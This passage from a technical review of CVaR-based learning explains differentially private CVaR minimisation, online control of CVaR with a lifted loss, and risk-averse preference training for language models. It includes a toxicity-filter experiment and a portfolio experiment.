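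Curi and colleagues concede that the worst-case reweighting may be too pessimistic to occur in practice. Their sampler kept the accuracy of ordinary training while lowering the CVaR, though the lifted loss lowered it further on the classification tasks. The sampler also had the highest test accuracy when they reversed the class balance between training and test data. They suggest that it benefits from the changing mixtures of examples it draws during training, so its success is partly evidence for not fully minimizing the CVaR.

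Taking the tail over groups of records, as Londschien does with taxi zones, also weakens the objection. The loss from a wrong label is then averaged over its group before CVaR picks the worst groups. This requires group labels, which CVaR over single records doesn't need.

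## Private learning and online control through the same lift

Any method that accepts convex Lipschitz losses can run on the lifted loss, including methods with goals beyond low excess risk. Mansouri uses the lift to train models that reveal little about any single record. Chen and colleagues, working from quite different assumptions, use it to hold the CVaR of a running system near a target while an adversary chooses the losses.

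### Differential privacy and sensitivity

A randomised algorithm is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs, the probability that the output lands in that set on one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability on the other, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record makes no output more than about 2.7 times as likely, so someone who sees the trained model learns little about that person. A positive δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

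Private algorithms usually add enough randomness to hide the largest change that one record can cause, called the sensitivity. For the mean of n losses in [0, B], the sensitivity is B/n. For the sample CVaR, it is B/(nτ), or B if nτ is below 1.

CVaR is the largest weighted mean of the losses over all weightings that give no record more than 1/(nτ). Replacing one record changes its loss by at most B, so each of these means changes by at most B/(nτ), and so does the largest. The change equals B/(nτ) when all the losses are zero and one becomes B. With ten records, τ = 0.2 and B = 9, this raises the CVaR from 0 to 4.5.

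With n = 100,000, τ = 0.01 and B = 1, the sensitivity is 0.001, a hundred times that of the mean. CVaR gives the most weight to rare records with high losses, and in many applications these belong to the unusual people who most need privacy protection.

Publishing the CVaR of one model privately still adds little error. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, gives ε-privacy when its average size is B/(εnτ). At ε = 1 that is 0.001, compared with a sampling error of about 0.03.

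Privacy adds somewhat more error when choosing among M models. Mansouri uses the exponential mechanism, which draws a model at random with probability proportional to exp(−εnτ × sample CVaR/(2B)). In the example, a model whose sample CVaR is 0.02 above the best is about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn than the best. The added error is of order B log(2M)/(εnτ), which for 1,000 models is about 0.008, against a sampling error of 0.087. For δ = 0 and ε up to 1, Mansouri proves that no private method improves on the rate for one model or for M models by more than a constant factor.

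### Feeding the lifted loss to a private optimiser

A model with continuous parameters needs a different method. Mansouri applies a private algorithm for stochastic convex optimisation, which Bassily, Feldman, Talwar and Thakurta published in 2019, to the scaled lifted loss. The algorithm requires a convex set of known diameter and, from each record, one convex loss with a known Lipschitz constant. The lifted loss meets these conditions but is not smooth, so the version of the theorem for non-smooth losses is needed.

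The lifted problem adds the threshold to the d model parameters, giving d + 1 in total. Each record still produces exactly one lifted loss, so replacing a record changes only one of the optimiser's inputs, and an optimiser that is private with respect to the lifted losses is also private with respect to the records. The learner can then discard the threshold, since further computation on a private output doesn't weaken its privacy.

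The excess risk on the lifted problem bounds the excess CVaR, as for any other method. At the best scale the product of steepness and diameter is (GD + B)/τ, so for ε at most 1 and δ at most 1/n² the guarantee is

expected excess CVaR ≤ ((GD + B)/τ) × (1/√n + √((d + 1) log(1/δ))/(εn)),

up to constants and logarithms. The private term is therefore about (GD + B)√(d log(1/δ))/(εnτ).

With ε = 1, n = 100,000 and τ = 0.01, εnτ is 1,000. The table omits constants, logarithms and the scale of the loss. It compares the private term with the corresponding term for minimising the mean on the same data.

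| Parameters d | CVaR: √d/(εnτ) | Mean: √d/(εn) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

At a million parameters, the private term for CVaR is as large as the loss range, so even a model chosen without looking at the data would satisfy the guarantee. Including the omitted factor √log(1/δ), which is 4.8 at δ = 1/n², lowers this threshold to about 43,000 parameters.

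For small models, the private term of the guarantee is smaller than the first term. With GD = B = 1, the first term is 0.63 at every d, while the private term at d = 100 is about 0.1, including the factor of 4.8. Counting how often losses exceed the threshold tightens the first term for ordinary gradient descent. It does not obviously help with the private term, because the noise has to hide the largest effect a record could have, however rarely a record has it.

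The Lipschitz constant G also matters more in private learning than in ordinary learning, because a private optimiser sets its noise according to G. If the loss on one record is steeper than G, an ordinary learner loses its accuracy guarantee, and a private one loses its privacy guarantee as well. A learner with unbounded features therefore has to clip them before training.

### The lower bound and the role of the threshold

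The tail embedding, which hides an ordinary learning problem in the worst τ of the records, also works under privacy. It places each ordinary record in at most one slot, so changing an ordinary record changes at most one record that the CVaR learner sees. A private CVaR learner on n records therefore gives a private ordinary learner on about 4nτ records, and the known limits on private ordinary learning carry over. For every private learner there is some distribution, which may depend on the learner, on which its expected excess CVaR is at least

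min{B, GD} × min{1, 1/√(nτ) + √d/(εnτ)},

up to constants, logarithms and a correction that shrinks exponentially in nτ.

The private terms in the two bounds depend on ε, n, τ and d in the same way. Their scales differ, as they do in the bounds without privacy, because one has GD + B where the other has the smaller of B and GD. Despite this difference, it is still true in the example, with a million parameters and εnτ = 1,000, that no private learner has a useful worst-case guarantee.

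Knowing the threshold in advance does not remove the error that privacy adds, even though the threshold is a quantile of the losses and private quantile estimation is a research problem of its own. Mansouri's proof for a single number shows this by comparing two populations. In the first, every loss is 0. In the second, the loss is B with a small probability p < τ and 0 otherwise. The best threshold is 0 in both, and the learner may know this, but the CVaR is 0 in the first and pB/τ in the second.

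Let ε = 1 and p = 1/n, so that a sample from the second population contains one nonzero loss on average. Under the privacy constraint, changing that record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of 2.7, so an algorithm cannot reliably tell the two populations apart. Their CVaRs differ by B/(nτ), or 0.001 in the example, which is also the size of the Laplace noise. The difficulty lies in averaging the tail privately, because knowing the threshold would replace GD + B with GD and remove one of the d + 1 dimensions but leave the factor 1/(εnτ).

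The convex result takes the private optimiser, the optimiser's error rate and the limits on private ordinary learning from earlier papers, which is why Mansouri calls it modular. His own contributions to it are the calculation for the scaled lift and the tail embedding. A better private optimiser would improve the upper bound with no change to the rest. The paper uses the imported theorem only for its accuracy guarantee and makes no claim about running time. The rates for one model and for a finite list are more secure, because the paper proves their upper and lower bounds directly with standard privacy tools.

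### Controlling CVaR round by round

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that records are independent draws. Their method is a form of conformal inference, which adjusts a system based on its observed errors and gives guarantees without a model of the data. In each round, an operator picks a setting x between 0 and 1, such as the strictness of a content filter. An adversary sees x and then chooses the loss L. After T rounds, the CVaR of the T losses should be at most a target plus an excess that vanishes as T grows.

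If the target concerned the mean loss, it would be enough for the operator to lower x by γ(L − target) after each round, where L is that round's loss and γ is a step size. Summing these changes shows that the total amount by which the losses exceed the target is (first x − last x)/γ. As long as x cannot drift far below 0, the average excess over T rounds shrinks like 1/T. This argument does not carry over to CVaR, which, unlike the mean, is not a sum over rounds.

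With the lifted loss, the operator is again controlling a sum. The operator now chooses x to hold the lifted loss at the target and, at the same time, η to keep the lifted loss close to the CVaR. For losses in [0, 1], the procedure is as follows, where q is a starting constant plus the sum of the squared slopes in η so far.

```
start with x in [0, 1] and η = 1/2
in each round:
    apply the setting x and observe the loss L
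    lifted ← η + (L − η)₊/τ
    x ← x − γ·(lifted − target)
    η ← the point of [0, 1] that minimises
        (sum of past lifted losses) + √q·(η − 1/2)²
```

With τ = 0.15, a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a first loss of 0.8 gives a lifted loss of 2.5, so the setting x falls by 0.12 and the threshold η rises to 0.8. A first loss of 0 gives a lifted loss of 0.5, so x falls by 0.02 and η drops to 0.41. A round with no loss therefore still tightens the setting while the threshold is above the target.

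The average lifted loss never falls below the CVaR when the threshold η is fixed, but it can when η changes between losses, a problem that does not arise in ordinary learning. If η equaled each loss in turn, every lifted loss would equal the original loss, and their average would be the mean. For the ten losses used earlier, the mean is 2.8 and the CVaR is 7.5. An operator could therefore hold the average lifted loss at the target while the CVaR was far above it.

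Chen and colleagues close this gap by bounding the threshold's regret from below as well as from above. The penalty in the update for η stops the threshold from jumping after each loss, so the average lifted loss can fall below the CVaR by at most √q/(4T).

The proof uses the upper bound on regret to limit how much the rounds with x below 0 add to the total. The method assumes that any x below 0 is completely safe, so the loss is at its minimum in these rounds. The lifted loss can still exceed the target if η does, and x then keeps falling even though nothing is going wrong.

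For τ up to 1/2, combining the two bounds gives

CVaR of the T losses ≤ target + K/√T, where K = ((1 − τ)/τ) × (1 + 1/(4τ)),

plus a term of order 1/T. At τ = 0.15, K is 15.1, and the operator needs about 23,000 rounds before the guaranteed excess is down to 0.1. At τ = 0.01, K is 2,574 and the same excess takes about 660 million rounds.

Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate, 1/√T instead of 1/T, to the nonlinearity of CVaR. They also prove that every way of choosing the threshold has regret of order √T on some sequence. This limits methods that rely on the threshold's regret, but it does not rule out a faster rate for CVaR control itself.

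The assumptions are very different from the private learner's. The loss need not be convex in x, or even continuous, because the proof uses convexity only in η. The data can be arbitrary, but the operator must know the range of the losses, have a safe setting to fall back on, and measure the actual loss after every round. The guarantee covers only the run as a whole, so the worst 15% of rounds could all fall in the same month.

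### The toxicity and portfolio experiments

The first experiment filtered responses that a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B, gave to prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. One classifier scored each response, and the filter rejected those scoring above x. A second classifier stood in for human judges, and the loss was its highest score among the accepted responses, or 0 if the filter rejected them all. A negative x rejects everything, so the safe setting exists. The responses came from a stable mixture, one that grew steadily more toxic, or one that also had sudden jumps.

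With τ = 0.15 and a target of 0.1, the CVaR settled near the target in all three cases, with larger fluctuations in the two shifting ones. For comparison, Chen and colleagues calibrated a fixed filter on the first 1,000 samples, which kept the CVaR well below the target by rejecting far more than necessary. The controller had much more information than the fixed filter, since it received the second classifier's verdict after every round. A deployed system would have to get that verdict from human raters or a trusted classifier.

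In the second experiment, x was the share of a portfolio held in the S&P 500, with the rest in ten-year US Treasuries, and the target was a CVaR of 1% on daily losses. From 1991 to 2025, the CVaR over a rolling 180-day window stayed close to the target, rising modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after the pandemic. With a fixed share, the CVaR swung widely with the markets.

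The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment because no setting was completely safe. Even when x fell below 0, the experiment held only Treasuries, which can lose money. The bound would also be too weak to explain the result. Over ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, K/√T is 0.30 times the range of the losses. If daily losses span a range of 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 0.03, three times the target. The controller did much better than this worst-case guarantee, as one would expect when losses are not chosen adversarially in response to x.

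### Preference learning

The formula also appears in the training of language models on human preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that treats this training as a game between two policies, which are probability distributions over responses. Each policy usually maximises its average chance of producing the preferred response. The paper replaces the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure such as CVaR, so that a policy cannot make up for losing badly to some responses by winning against others.

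The guarantee requires strong monotonicity, a counterpart of strong convexity for games. Each player incurs a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and the penalty's weight must exceed twice a number that measures how much the risk measure distorts the game. The reweighting in the risk measure must also have a cap, which is 1/τ for CVaR. The KL divergence between the learned and true equilibrium policies then shrinks in proportion to 1/(τ²n) for n comparisons.

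Two details weaken the result for language models. The stated bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible responses, N, but the lemmas behind it depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. That is about n/N² times, and N is enormous for a language model. The paper also says that its CVaR estimates are unbiased, but according to a footnote, choosing the threshold from a finite batch introduces some bias, which is the same minibatch bias as before.

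The experiments used a language model fine-tuned on a dataset of preferences with safety labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a response was both preferred to and safer than the opponent's, averaged over the worst 12.5% of prompts in each group.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
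| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

CVaR training helped on random prompts and, less clearly, on prompts where safety and preference conflicted. It made no real difference on the two groups of harmful prompts. The evaluation used 100 samples, and the spreads on random prompts were 9 to 12 points, about as large as the biggest gain. Training on the worst 12.5% did worse than training on the worst 25% in three of the four groups, even though the evaluation also used the worst 12.5%. However, training took the CVaR over the opponent's responses, while the evaluation took it over prompts.
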